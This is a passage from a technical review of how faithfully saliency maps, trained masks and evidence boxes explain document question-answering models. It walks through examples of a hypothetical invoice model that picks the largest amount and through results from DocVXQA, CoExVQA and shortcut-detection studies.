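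Such a map may still help a user find the relevant part of a long page. If ColPali receives only the question, its map indicates where to look independently of the answer. If the answer were "5,000" but the map highlighted a "Total" line with a different amount, the user would have good reason to check the invoice. The mismatch would suggest a possible error, but the map would not explain how the model reached its answer.

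### Memory, copies and thresholds

When a model answers from memory, the answer has no source on the page, but the attention weights always add up to 1. Pinto and colleagues removed all the text from the page, and Donut still gave 26 of the memorised answers. An attention map for one of these answers would spread its full weight over the remaining lines and blank paper.

Occlusion does better in principle, since hiding parts of an irrelevant page should barely change the probability. However, plotting software often divides all scores by the highest one. The region with the largest fall in probability then gets a score of 1 and the brightest colour, even if that fall is only 0.002. Showing the original scale next to the map would make clear how small the fall is.

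Attention and occlusion maps can disagree when a value appears more than once in a document. If the invoice prints 1,440 twice, attention may highlight both places, while occlusion gives each a score of only about 0.02 because the other copy remains visible.

A threshold can remove the label from a map even if the model relies on it. Suppose a model gives an amount 4 points for being the largest and 8 for having the right label. If we swap "Total" and "Subtotal", it answers 1,200 with a probability of 0.98, as a grounded model should. If we just hide "Total", 1,440 keeps its 4 points for size, so its probability falls only from almost 1 to 0.96. The occlusion score is about 0.04 for the label and 1 for the value. A threshold of 0.05, the lowest that Souibgui and colleagues used for raw attention, would delete the label from this map.

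Souibgui and colleagues also put boxes around connected highlights and kept the three boxes with the highest scores. This makes a map easier to read, but if an invoice shows the total three times, those could take up all three boxes.

Souibgui and colleagues fed the regions highlighted by each method back into the model for a page with the question "What is the total amount?" and the answer "$180,000". The model still answered correctly with the regions from every method except Grad-CAM. They caution that this is weak evidence for the maps, because the model will use any visible number as the answer even if nothing connects it with the total.

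### Finding shortcuts that researchers have planted

To measure whether maps reveal shortcuts, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such models by inserting artificial tokens into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, a single token determined the correct class. In another, a token counted only if a second token was present, and in the third, the class depended on the order of two tokens.

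Models that trained on these texts were right on at least 99.7 percent of new examples with the tokens. Models that trained on the original texts scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the examples could have given the answer away. Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the planted tokens were at the top of each method's ranking. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The table shows the lowest and highest precision across three datasets:

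| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

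The first two methods use the same gradients, but one takes the length of each word's gradient vector and the other takes the mean of its components. For BERT, this choice determines whether the map finds nearly every planted token or fewer than half. Gradient times input was perfect for single tokens in the LSTM but poor in BERT, so a good result with one model is little reason to trust the same method on another. The figures come from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much.

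The results for pairs of tokens are more relevant to documents, since field grounding also depends on two things together. A method that finds only one token of each pair gets a precision of about 0.5. Gradient length found almost all the pairs in BERT, but even a perfect ranking can't show that the order of the tokens in a pair mattered. Bastings and colleagues also doubt that people could recognise even a simple rule about word positions from a dozen highlights.

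*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. One class in the training data carried a cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as dependent on the cue if adding it to images the model had assigned to other classes switched more than 85 percent of them to the marked class. Models with a rate below 10 percent for every cue counted as normal.

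For visible cues, gradient maps usually highlighted the cue in models that depended on it, but they often did so in normal models too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradient maps of dog photographs with a tag, dependent models scored 0.71 and normal models 0.76. On the hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it. None of the four gradient methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

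They also compared maps of dependent and normal models on images without the tag, since a user who doesn't suspect a tag might look only at such images. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps did differ. However, a user normally has only one model and can't make this comparison, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that recognises dog breeds. The median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a gradient map, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The map may have raised doubts, but it didn't lead people to reject the model. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and also had results from TCAV, which tests whether a model responds to a concept the user names.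 TCAV resembles a label test because the user has to decide in advance what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this pessimism by proposing a different way to measure how well explanations reveal an unknown shortcut. The measure is designed to compare all types of explanation, and the paper argues that some of them may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since explanations can differ measurably between two models even if a person who sees only one explanation wouldn't notice a problem.

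### A shortcut that ignores a relation

A map can mark tags and artificial tokens, but the largest-amount model has a different fault. It ignores the relation between a label and a value. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on models with a comparable fault. They generated grids of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" In one dataset, some blue pentagons were not to the left of the circle, so a model had to check their positions. In the other, all of them were, so a model could ignore the words "left of the red circle" and count every blue pentagon.

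This shortcut always gives the right answer in the second dataset but only 36 percent of the time in the first. Belsare and colleagues trained an MDETR model on each. The spatial model, trained on the first dataset, answered almost every question in it correctly. The model trained on the second, which they call a bag-of-words model because it ignores how the words relate, scored 100 percent on its own dataset and 49 percent on the first. It correctly answered every question in the first dataset that asked only about an object's shape and colour, so its errors came from the spatial relations.

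They then compared three methods that are meant to explain how a model combines an image with a question. DIME separates the effects of the image and the question from the effect of their combination. MultiSHAP measures how pairs of image patches and words act together, and the version of MultiViz they used relies on gradients. They didn't test raw attention, rollout or Grad-CAM. Their main measure was the share of a map's total weight that falls on the correct objects *C*:

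$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} |M_j|}{\sum_j |M_j|}.$$

MultiViz averaged about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored 0.616 for the spatial model and 0.689 for the bag-of-words model. Belsare and colleagues conclude that these methods do not distinguish real spatial reasoning from the shortcut, and that MultiSHAP even scores the shortcut more favourably.

The averages are weaker evidence than they seem because each model was tested on its own dataset. In the bag-of-words model's dataset, every blue pentagon is in the right place, so a perfectly faithful map of the shortcut would also highlight the correct objects. The ordinary invoice poses the same problem because its largest amount is the total. Telling the models apart requires comparing their maps on grids with misplaced pentagons. Belsare and colleagues also ran the bag-of-words model on such grids, but the two MultiSHAP averages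 don't provide this comparison.

A better argument against MultiSHAP is that its maps for the spatial model highlighted every object of the right shape and colour, including those in the wrong place. We would expect this from a model that ignores position, but the spatial model answered these questions correctly. However, a model has to process a misplaced object to exclude it, so a faithful map might give that object some weight, though it is hard to say how much would be too much.

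The measure also depends on how many objects are correct. For one group of questions on sparse grids, MultiSHAP scored 0.60 when the model had to count objects and 0.43 when it only had to say whether any were present. A map's weight is more likely to fall on correct objects if they cover more of the grid. For the same reason, a document map may score better on a long address than on a short invoice number without being more faithful.

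Belsare and colleagues also tested methods that give a single number for the whole model. One of them, EMAP, attributed about 60 percent of the bag-of-words model's predictive power to combining image and question. They regard this as a false sign of deeper reasoning, but the shortcut does combine the two, since the model needs the question to identify which shape to count and the image to count it. An invoice model that returns the largest amount only when the question contains the word "total" would also need both. So evidence that a model combines image and question doesn't show that it uses the relation the question asks about.

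### When the cue has its own place

A map that is faithful to a shortcut can expose it. For example, a model that has memorised a supplier's template might give the last amount on the page a score of 4 if the supplier's logo is visible, and otherwise give every amount 0. Hiding the logo lowers the probability of 1,440 from 0.96 to 0.33, while hiding "Total" changes nothing, so the occlusion map has a bright spot on the logo with a score of 0.63. A user who sees that a picture in the letterhead affects the predicted total has good reason to suspect a shortcut.

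This works because the logo is separate from the value and the user knows it should be irrelevant. For gradient maps, Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise using inputs that contain the suspected cue and explaining the output that the cue favours. For a template, this means using pages with the supplier's logo and explaining the value in the usual place. Gradient maps from normal models can also show a bright tag, so hiding the logo is a necessary check.

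In the largest-amount model, the cue is the number's size, which has no location separate from the number itself, so the maps highlight the cue and the answer together. The only sign of the shortcut in the occlusion map is that "Total" is dark. This sign is useful if the regions are small enough to separate labels from values and the total appears only once. But the label can also be faint in a model that uses it along with other cues, as in the example with 4 points for size and 8 for the label. A dark label is therefore a reason to swap the labels and see whether the answer follows them.

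## Masks trained together with the answer

Attention, gradient and occlusion maps come from models that have already been trained. Two document VQA systems, DocVXQA and CoExVQA, instead make the map part of the model. They choose a region of the page, hide the rest, and answer the question from what remains visible. The region therefore affects the answer, which isn't guaranteed with an attention map. Finding out why the system chose that region is harder, and the most common test of such regions doesn't help much.

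### The keep-only test

The keep-only test hides everything except one region and runs the model on the same question again. If the answer stays the same, the region is sufficient for that answer.

Suppose we show the two invented models only the number 1,440 and ask for the total. They choose among the visible amounts, so both answer 1,440 with probability 1. If we show them only 240, both answer 240 with probability 1. Since they return any amount shown alone, we can't learn from the first test how they chose 1,440 on the full page.

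The test is more useful if the models can decline to answer. The table gives them the same "not stated" option as before, with a fixed score of 2:

| Visible part of the page | Label reader | Largest-amount model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | "Not stated" (0.88) | 1,440 (0.88) |
| 240 | "Not stated" (0.88) | 240 (0.88) |
| "Total" and 1,440 | 1,440 (0.88) | 1,440 (0.88) |

The label reader now answers only when the label is visible, while the largest-amount model still answers with any number. Real models rarely decline to answer so readily; Yuan and colleagues' masking experiment produced few "Not answerable" replies. A keep-only test on a real model therefore needs a second run that shows only a wrong value, such as 240. If the model returns 240, its correct answer of 1,440 in the first run is no evidence for the map.

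### How DocVXQA learns its mask

Souibgui and colleagues built DocVXQA on Pix2Struct. It answers a question in four steps:

1. Pix2Struct processes the question and the full page.
2. A small added network, the mask head, gives each image patch a score between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the patch vectors, the decoder's attention and the patch positions.
3. The system multiplies the page by these scores, so that patches with low scores disappear.
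4. Pix2Struct answers the question again from the masked page.

The training objective comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. If *X* is the page, *M* the mask, *X* ⊙ *M* the masked page and *Y* the answer, the aim is to minimise

$$\beta\, I(X; X \odot M) - I(X \odot M; Y).$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another. The first term favours masks that keep little of the page, and the second favours masks that keep the information needed to answer. The constant *β* sets the balance between them.

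Neither term is easy to calculate for a page image. For the second, Souibgui and colleagues used the identity

$$I(X \odot M; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X \odot M),$$

where *H* is entropy, or uncertainty. The uncertainty about the answers in the dataset is fixed, so the mask only has to reduce the uncertainty that remains after the model has received the masked page. The ordinary training loss for the correct answer approximates this. For the first term, they tried a direct estimate of mutual information, but it didn't work well. They replaced it with a penalty on the size of the mask values and on differences between neighbouring patches, which leads to small, connected regions.

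On the invoice, these two terms favour a mask that shows only the value, 1,440, for both invented models. With the whole page visible, each model gives 1,440 a probability of 0.96, so the loss is 0.036. With only 1,440 visible, the loss is 0. Adding the word "Total" can't reduce the loss further, and it makes the mask larger.

The mask had the same tendency in practice. Souibgui and colleagues write that it often overfitted to the answer itself and became a copy of the answer in visual form. They added a third term to bring in more context, which pulls the mask towards a heatmap *M*ₚ from the retrieval model ColPali. The full loss is

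$$\gamma\, \text{MSE}(M_p, M) + \beta\, L_1 + \text{CE}(Y, \hat{Y}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two maps, *L*₁ the penalty on the mask, and CE the loss for the answer *Ŷ*. The weights were *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 5.

The system was trained on DocVQA with one, two and all three terms to measure the effect of each. The pixel ratio is the share of the page that the mask leaves visible.

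| Training terms | Accuracy | ANLS | Pixel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Correct answer, small mask | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Correct answer, small mask, ColPali | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

Without a penalty on mask size, the model kept the whole page. Adding the penalty shrank the mask to 2 percent of the page, and accuracy fell to 0.19, probably because such a small mask leaves out everything useful if it is in the wrong place. Using ColPali's heatmap doubled the accuracy but made the mask more than eleven times as large. An equally large mask with randomly chosen surroundings would show how much of the gain came from relevant context, but Souibgui and colleagues report no such control.

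ColPali would probably highlight "Total" for a question about the total, so the third term also rewards a mask that includes the word. A label may therefore appear in a DocVXQA mask only because ColPali highlighted it, even if the model didn't use it to find the answer.

### How the masks compare

Souibgui and colleagues used a keep-only test to compare their masks with those from other methods. They turned each map into a mask by applying a threshold, with higher thresholds hiding more of the page. They then ran the masked page through their own fine-tuned Pix2Struct and scored the answer.

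| Map and threshold | DocVQA pixel ratio | DocVQA accuracy / ANLS | PFL-DocVQA pixel ratio | PFL-DocVQA accuracy / ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original Pix2Struct | 1.00 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.92 |
| None, DocVXQA | 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| Raw attention, 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.06 / 0.13 |
| Raw attention, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
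| Attention rollout, 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| ColPali, 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.39 |
| DocVXQA, 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.66 |
| DocVXQA, 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.30 / 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.54 |

DocVXQA's regions are clearly more useful to the model than those from attention or gradients. On DocVQA, the model did better when shown the 11 percent of the page selected by DocVXQA than when shown the 20 percent selected by raw attention. DocVXQA's improvement over ColPali was small on DocVQA and large on invoices.

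The comparison may favour DocVXQA, since its model trained on its own masks and could have adapted to their shape. Other maps might do better with a model trained on their masks. Before the test, Souibgui and colleagues also removed blank background from every map and reduced the map to its three best boxes. A box may include text with a low mask score. With DocVXQA, the first box alone left 21 percent of the page visible, which could be enough to show all the amounts and their labels on an invoice.

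Mask training also weakened the model, whose accuracy on whole invoice pages fell from 0.80 to 0.57. Souibgui and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of learning from masked and unmasked pages at once. A DocVXQA mask therefore describes the new model, and the original Pix2Struct may not choose its answers in the same way.

### The $180,000 page

The problem with showing 240 alone also arises on the page with the answer "$180,000", where the model gave the correct amount with every mask except Grad-CAM's. It did so even with the raw attention map, at thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

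Souibgui and colleagues' warning about this test concerns a single page, but it also applies to the large comparison. If the model returns any visible number, its accuracy on masked pages mainly measures whether the mask leaves the right value visible and hides competing ones. This helps assess how well a method locates answers, but it can't show whether the model located them by their labels.

Souibgui and colleagues prefer their own mask for this page because, they say, it isolates all the text that contributes to the answer, and they call it an accurate picture of the model's reasoning. But the keep-only test gave the same result for their mask as for the others, so their preference is based on how the mask looks, which is evidence that it is plausible.

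To test whether the label in the mask matters, one could keep the mask fixed and change the word "total" inside it, ideally with a second amount visible. On the invoice, one could show "Subtotal 1,200" and "Total 1,440", then swap the labels. The label reader would switch to 1,200 with a probability of 0.98, while the largest-amount model would still answer 1,440.

### Hiding an answer in the choice of region

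A mask trained together with the answer can also end up encoding that answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks to make the final answer correct. A selector chooses which parts of the input to show, and a predictor answers from those parts. The selector receives the whole input, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of region.

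A clear example uses small images of handwritten digits. In a method called L2X, the selector showed the predictor only one of an image's 784 pixels, but the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0 percent of the time. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The two networks had developed a code in which the position of the pixel stood for the digit.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this code is optimal when the input fully determines the answer, there are no more possible answers than input features, and larger selections are penalized more. Under these conditions, the best selector shows at most one feature. There are ten digits and 784 pixels, so there are enough pixels to assign a different one to each digit.

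To detect such codes, they proposed EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. The positions of these random masks carry no information about the answer, so the predictor can't learn a code. The predictor is then given the regions that the selector chose. With the L2X pixels, its accuracy was 11.4 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. For a second method, INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 percent.

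Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test can miss these codes because it trains a new model on the selected regions, which can learn them too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to this kind of retraining. A high score after retraining may mean that the locations of the hidden parts reveal the answer.

DocVXQA could have learned to encode answers in the shape of its mask, because its encoder and mask head train together, although the ColPali term limits the mask's freedom. Digit recognition has only ten possible answers, but each new invoice can have a different total, and encoding "1,440" in the mask's shape would be much harder than showing the number. A code is more plausible for questions with few possible answers, such as whether someone ticked a box, or for company names that recur in the training data. Souibgui and colleagues don't report a test with EVAL-X. A simple check would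 be to keep the mask's shape, erase the text inside it, and see whether the model still gives the correct answer.

### Why the label can disappear

Jethani and colleagues describe a second problem that matters more for invoices. Some features, which they call control flow features, only determine which other features are relevant. In their artificial data, an eleventh number determined which of the other ten produced the answer. A selector can use this number to choose the relevant ones but leave it hidden from the predictor, which doesn't need it because the selection already shows which rule applies. They prove that when the answer has this structure and training penalizes larger selections, the preferred solution leaves out the control flow feature.

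The label "Total" has the same function on an invoice. It determines which amount to copy, and that amount is then enough to write the answer. A mask head that reads the label correctly could select 1,440 and hide "Total", producing the same mask as one that ignores the label and selects the largest amount. A label missing from one of these masks is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. In an occlusion map, a dark label at least means that hiding it had little effect on the answer.

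In three artificial datasets, selectors trained together with their predictors included the eleventh number in only 24 to 62 percent of cases. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, included it every time. Its predictor trains on random masks, as in EVAL-X, so encoding the answer in the mask doesn't improve the predictions. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8 percent accurate with its own predictor and 86.7 percent accurate under EVAL-X.

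Training the predictor on invoices with random parts hidden should similarly help with labels. If the predictor receives a single amount with no label, and the position gives no clue, that amount is the total in only one case out of three. A visible "Total" next to the amount removes the uncertainty. Training a selector to make this predictor accurate would therefore favor including the label.

But this doesn't reveal the largest-amount shortcut either. Suppose we train the new predictor to reproduce the largest-amount model's answers. On ordinary invoices, the amount next to "Total" is also the largest, so the label helps predict the model's answer. The selector would therefore include "Total" even though the model never used it. To tell the two rules apart, we would again need invoices where they give different answers.

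Explanations can also score well on EVAL-X without describing any model's reasoning. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) took the label that a model had predicted for a film review and picked words from the review that were typical of that label, using no other information about the model. With only ten tokens per review, these explanations reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7 percent, too high for the test to flag them. EVAL-X can check whether a region supports an answer, but not whether the model used that region.

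### CoExVQA separates finding from reading

Indrehus and colleagues divide the task into stages. Their system, CoExVQA, first predicts a heatmap of the parts of the page that are relevant to the question. It then predicts a box around the answer, hides the rest of the page, and writes the answer from the box alone. In more detail:

1. The encoder turns the page and the question into patch vectors *E*.
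2. A network called the question projector gives each patch a relevance score. These scores form the heatmap *H*.
3. The heatmap modifies the patch vectors.
4. A second network, the answer projector, predicts the centre, width and height of the answer box *b* from the modified vectors.
5. The system either blanks out everything outside the box or crops the page to the box and enlarges it.
6. The encoder processes this new image with the question, and the decoder writes the answer.

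If ℳ(*x*; *b*) is the page *x* after masking or cropping, the last two steps are

$$\hat{y} = \text{Dec}\big(\text{Enc}(\mathcal{M}(x; b), q), q\big).$$

DocVXQA learned its masks mostly from the correct answers and ColPali's heatmaps. CoExVQA also receives a target for the answer box, which an automatic procedure sets by finding a line in the OCR text that matches the answer and taking its position. Training then rewards boxes that overlap the target and have about the same centre and size. Text matching can pick the wrong occurrence of a repeated value, as it could in the original DocVQA baselines. In a manual check of 200 examples, about 86 percent of the targets were acceptable. The target for *H* is a heatmap from a small model related to ColPali.

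Unlike masking tests, this design shows which 1,440 the decoder read when an invoice prints the number in two places, because the decoder receives page content only from the box. The box also helps distinguish errors in locating the answer from errors in reading it. When asked about publication expenses in 1987, the system answered 10,646 instead of 10,596, but the box was in the right place, so the mistake was in the reading.

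### Results and patch counts

Cropping worked much better than blanking out the rest of the page:

| System | Patches | DocVQA accuracy / ANLS | PFL-DocVQA accuracy / ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, whole page | 4,096 | – / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.92 |
| DocVXQA | 1,024 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.66 |
| CoExVQA, page blanked outside the box | 512 | 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.63 |
| CoExVQA, crop | 512 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.78 |

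The crop version scored 12 ANLS points higher than DocVXQA on invoices but 11 points lower on DocVQA. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that the larger size of the invoice dataset explains the difference. The boxes covered an average of 76 percent of the target area on invoices, compared with 37 percent on DocVQA.

The invoices' repeated layouts may also have helped, because the answer projector could learn where a particular supplier prints the total and put the box there without reading the label. Indrehus and colleagues don't give separate results for suppliers seen in training and new ones. VT5 had a 9.4-point advantage on known suppliers, so this comparison would be worthwhile.

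The number of patches limits how much detail a model receives, and it differs by a factor of eight between the systems in the table. This makes it hard to estimate how much a model's score drops when it also has to explain its answers. Indrehus and colleagues give unmasked Pix2Struct an ANLS of 0.77 on DocVQA, while Souibgui and colleagues give it 0.68. DocVXQA, which answers from a masked page, scores 0.23 below the first figure and 0.14 below the second. Low resolution may account for part of either gap, so neither can be attributed to explanation alone.

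Another result also suggests that low resolution hurt CoExVQA on DocVQA. When training didn't penalise box area, the predicted boxes were on average 334 times as large as the targets. This version had access to far more of the page, but its ANLS was 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 of the best version with smaller boxes. The larger boxes should have helped if the smaller ones had mainly hurt by hiding context.

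### Reading a value without choosing it

To measure the decoder separately, Indrehus and colleagues retrained the model with the true answer box instead of a predicted one. With a crop of this box, the model scored 0.87 ANLS on DocVQA, compared with 0.77 for Pix2Struct with the whole page. When they kept the page at its original size and blanked out everything outside the box, the model scored only 0.54.

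The two versions show the same text, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.54 probably comes from the size of the text. The boxes that CoExVQA predicts cover less than 3 percent of the page, and the crop enlarges them to fill all 512 patches. The model would need more than 17,000 patches to show a whole page in as much detail. The comparison between 0.87 and 0.77 is not a fair test of whether context helps, because the decoder with the crop had sharper text, extra training on such crops, and no need to find the answer.

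The result still shows that the decoder can transcribe a value without its label. A target box covers a whole line of OCR text, which may be "Total 1,440" instead of just "1,440", but for about 61 percent of the validation targets, the line matched the answer exactly. Even if the decoder had a perfect score on the rest, it would have to average about (0.87 − 0.39) / 0.61 = 0.79 on these targets to reach the overall score of 0.87. It must therefore have read most of them correctly with no label in the box.

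With predicted boxes, ANLS drops from 0.87 to 0.43. So most of the difficulty is in finding the answer, and this is also where a shortcut would be. On the invoice, two answer projectors could box the same amount for different reasons. One looks for "Total" and boxes the amount next to it, while the other boxes the largest amount. The decoder receives the same crop from both and writes 1,440. The box shows where the number came from, but not how the projector chose that field, because the choice came before the box.

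The heatmap is meant to explain that earlier choice, but it is trained to match a retrieval model's heatmap, which depends only on the page and the question. Either answer projector could therefore come with a heatmap that is bright over "Total" and 1,440.

A label test would be easy to run on this system because the box is part of the output. If someone swaps the labels "Total" and "Subtotal", the box should move to 1,200. The test would work even when the decoder misreads a number, since the box's position shows which field the system chose. Indrehus and colleagues instead tested the system by masking the heatmap.

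### Testing the faithfulness of the heatmap

In their masking experiment, Indrehus and colleagues compared the predicted heatmap with the one from the retrieval model. They set the scores of the patches that were important in both to zero, then let the system continue. In a second version, they also erased the vectors of those patches. As controls, they did the same to the patches outside this overlap. The results are for DocVQA:

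| Masked part | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.335 | 0.433 |
| Heatmap, relevant patches | 0.281 | 0.375 |
| Heatmap, other patches | 0.323 | 0.423 |
| Heatmap and vectors, relevant patches | 0.175 | 0.254 |
| Heatmap and vectors, other patches | 0.357 | 0.457 |

Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the system is faithful to its heatmap. The relevant patches matter more than the others, and removing the others helps a little. But the system keeps 84 percent of its accuracy without the relevant part of the heatmap, so most of its performance doesn't depend on that part of the explanation.

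The reason is in the third step, where the heatmap modifies the patch vectors. For each patch, the system calculates

$$\tilde{E} = E \odot (1 + \gamma(H)) + \beta(H),$$

where *γ* and *β* are learned functions of the patch's heatmap score. If the score is zero, *E* usually remains in the result. The heatmap can make a patch more or less prominent, but it can't remove it. Indrehus and colleagues acknowledge that this step isn't a strict bottleneck. Their study of different ways to apply the heatmap also suggests that its content has a modest effect. Without any training towards the retrieval model's heatmap, the predicted boxes covered 14.4 percent of the target area in that experiment. With the strongest such training, they covered 15.6 percent.

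When the vectors are erased too, the system still keeps 52 percent of its accuracy, which seems odd if the missing patches contained the relevant evidence. One explanation is that the encoder has already spread information from each patch to others, so the remaining vectors may be enough to locate the answer. The crop also comes from the original page, so once the box is in the right place, the decoder can read the value even though its patch vector was erased.

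The size of the masked region makes the results harder to interpret. Indrehus and colleagues computed the overlap from the "top-k=0.70" of both maps. If this means the highest-scoring 70 percent of patches in each, the overlap covers at least 40 percent of the page and may cover as much as 70 percent. Masking so much would hurt most systems, and the controls don't necessarily cover the same area. Erasing a random half of the relevant patches and their vectors lowered accuracy only slightly, from 0.335 to 0.328. Accuracy dropped sharply only when at least 90 percent were erased. Indrehus and colleagues see this sharp drop as evidence against leakage, but it could also mean that many patches contain the same information.

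The experiment doesn't separate labels from values either, because the relevant region probably contains both. Masking only the patch with "Total" would be a better test of whether the system used the label to place the box.

They make a stronger claim about the last stage, calling CoExVQA faithful by construction because the decoder can't receive any part of the page outside the box. The box does limit what the decoder receives from the page, but the decoder also has the question and whatever it learned in training. In one of their own examples, the question was "What is the total bill amount?" and the predicted box was over a part of the page with no readable text. The system still answered "$1,000.00", when the correct amount was 262.05.

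Indrehus and colleagues use this example to show that users can see where an answer comes from. A user who checked the box would reject the answer. But the boxed area has no readable text, so the decoder must have supplied a plausible amount by itself. The box determines what the decoder receives, but it can't guarantee that the answer is based on that input. Giving the decoder blank crops with the same question would show how often it guesses and what it guesses. If a guess happened to be right, a box in the right place would wrongly suggest that the decoder had read the answer from the document.

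### What readers thought of the explanations

Both papers include user studies. Souibgui and colleagues showed 42 people ten documents, each with a question, the correct answer and four masked versions of the page. Participants rated each masked version from 1 to 5 on how confidently they could answer from it alone, and on whether it clearly contained all the necessary information and nothing else.

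| Mask | Context | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, threshold 0.50 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Raw attention, threshold 0.25 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| ColPali | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| DocVXQA | 4.49 | 3.56 |

In a second study, 12 people compared masks from DocVXQA and ColPali. They preferred DocVXQA in 163 of 252 trials, or 64.7 percent.

These ratings show that people find DocVXQA's masks useful. The clarity rating also covered whether the mask fully explained the model's reasoning, but participants could not know how the model had reasoned. They could only judge whether the visible text would have been enough for them to answer the question. A person needs the word "Total" to answer with confidence, so a mask that includes it would probably get a high rating even if the model did not use it.

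Indrehus and colleagues gave 17 people a more practical task. First, the participants saw six predictions with their heatmaps and boxes, and judged whether each was correct. They accepted 88 percent of the correct predictions and rejected 91 percent of the wrong ones. For another six examples, they had to find the answer themselves using the explanation. They succeeded 88 percent of the time when the system was right, but only 15 percent of the time when it was wrong.

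So the box can help people catch errors, although each part of the study had only two wrong predictions. Participants found the box more useful than the heatmap. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement was 6 that the box helped them verify an answer, but only 3.71 that the heatmap matched where they would look. They also tended to agree (5.29) that the heatmap sometimes looked plausible while highlighting irrelevant regions.

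They gave 4.76 to the statement that the highlighted regions matched what the model relied on. This rating isn't independent evidence of faithfulness, because they had already been told in the instructions that the system answered using only information inside the box.

Neither study tested whether people could tell when the model had reached a correct answer by a shortcut. They would probably notice a box around the wrong amount on the invoice with a credit limit of 5,000, but on an ordinary invoice the largest-amount rule would put the box around the correct total.

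## Evidence boxes and citations given by vision-language models

A general vision-language model can cite evidence for its answer if the prompt asks for it. When asked "What is the total?", it might write "1,440" followed by the coordinates of a box, a quoted passage with a page number, or a sentence about where the amount appears. The decoder that writes the answer also generates the box as text, and it has access to the whole page throughout, whereas the decoder in CoExVQA received only the part of the page inside the box.

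If the model writes the answer *y* first and then the box *b*, the probability of the pair is

$$p(y, b \mid x, q) = p(y \mid x, q)\; p(b \mid y, x, q).$$

The first factor determines the answer, and the second can follow any rule that leads to a sensible box, such as "find the line that contains the answer". Asking for the box first changes the factors to *p*(*b* | *x*, *q*) and *p*(*y* | *b*, *x*, *q*), but the second factor still depends on the page *x*, so the answer need not come from the box. The model's internal state may also determine the answer before the model outputs the first coordinate.

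Suppose both invented models draw their boxes by searching for the line that contains their answer. Each returns "1,440" with a box around "Total 1,440". The box from the model that picks the largest amount includes the word "Total", although that word had no effect on that model's answer.

### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong boxes

Benchmarks compare the answer with a reference answer and the box with a reference box, which gives four combinations. Here they are for the example invoice, with a credit limit of 5,000 added to it:

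| | Right box | Wrong box |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 1,440, box around "Total 1,440" | 1,440, box around "Tax 240" |
| **Wrong answer** | 1,200, box around "Total 1,440" | 5,000, box around "Credit limit 5,000" |

A correct answer looks suspicious when the model's evidence box surrounds the wrong line, such as the tax instead of the total. The model may have answered from memory, but it may also have read the correct line and then written the wrong coordinates.

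Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer with the right evidence "faithful incorrectness". The term fits a model that boxes the total and misreads it as 1,448. If the model boxes the total but answers 1,200, that number must have come from another line, so the term doesn't apply.

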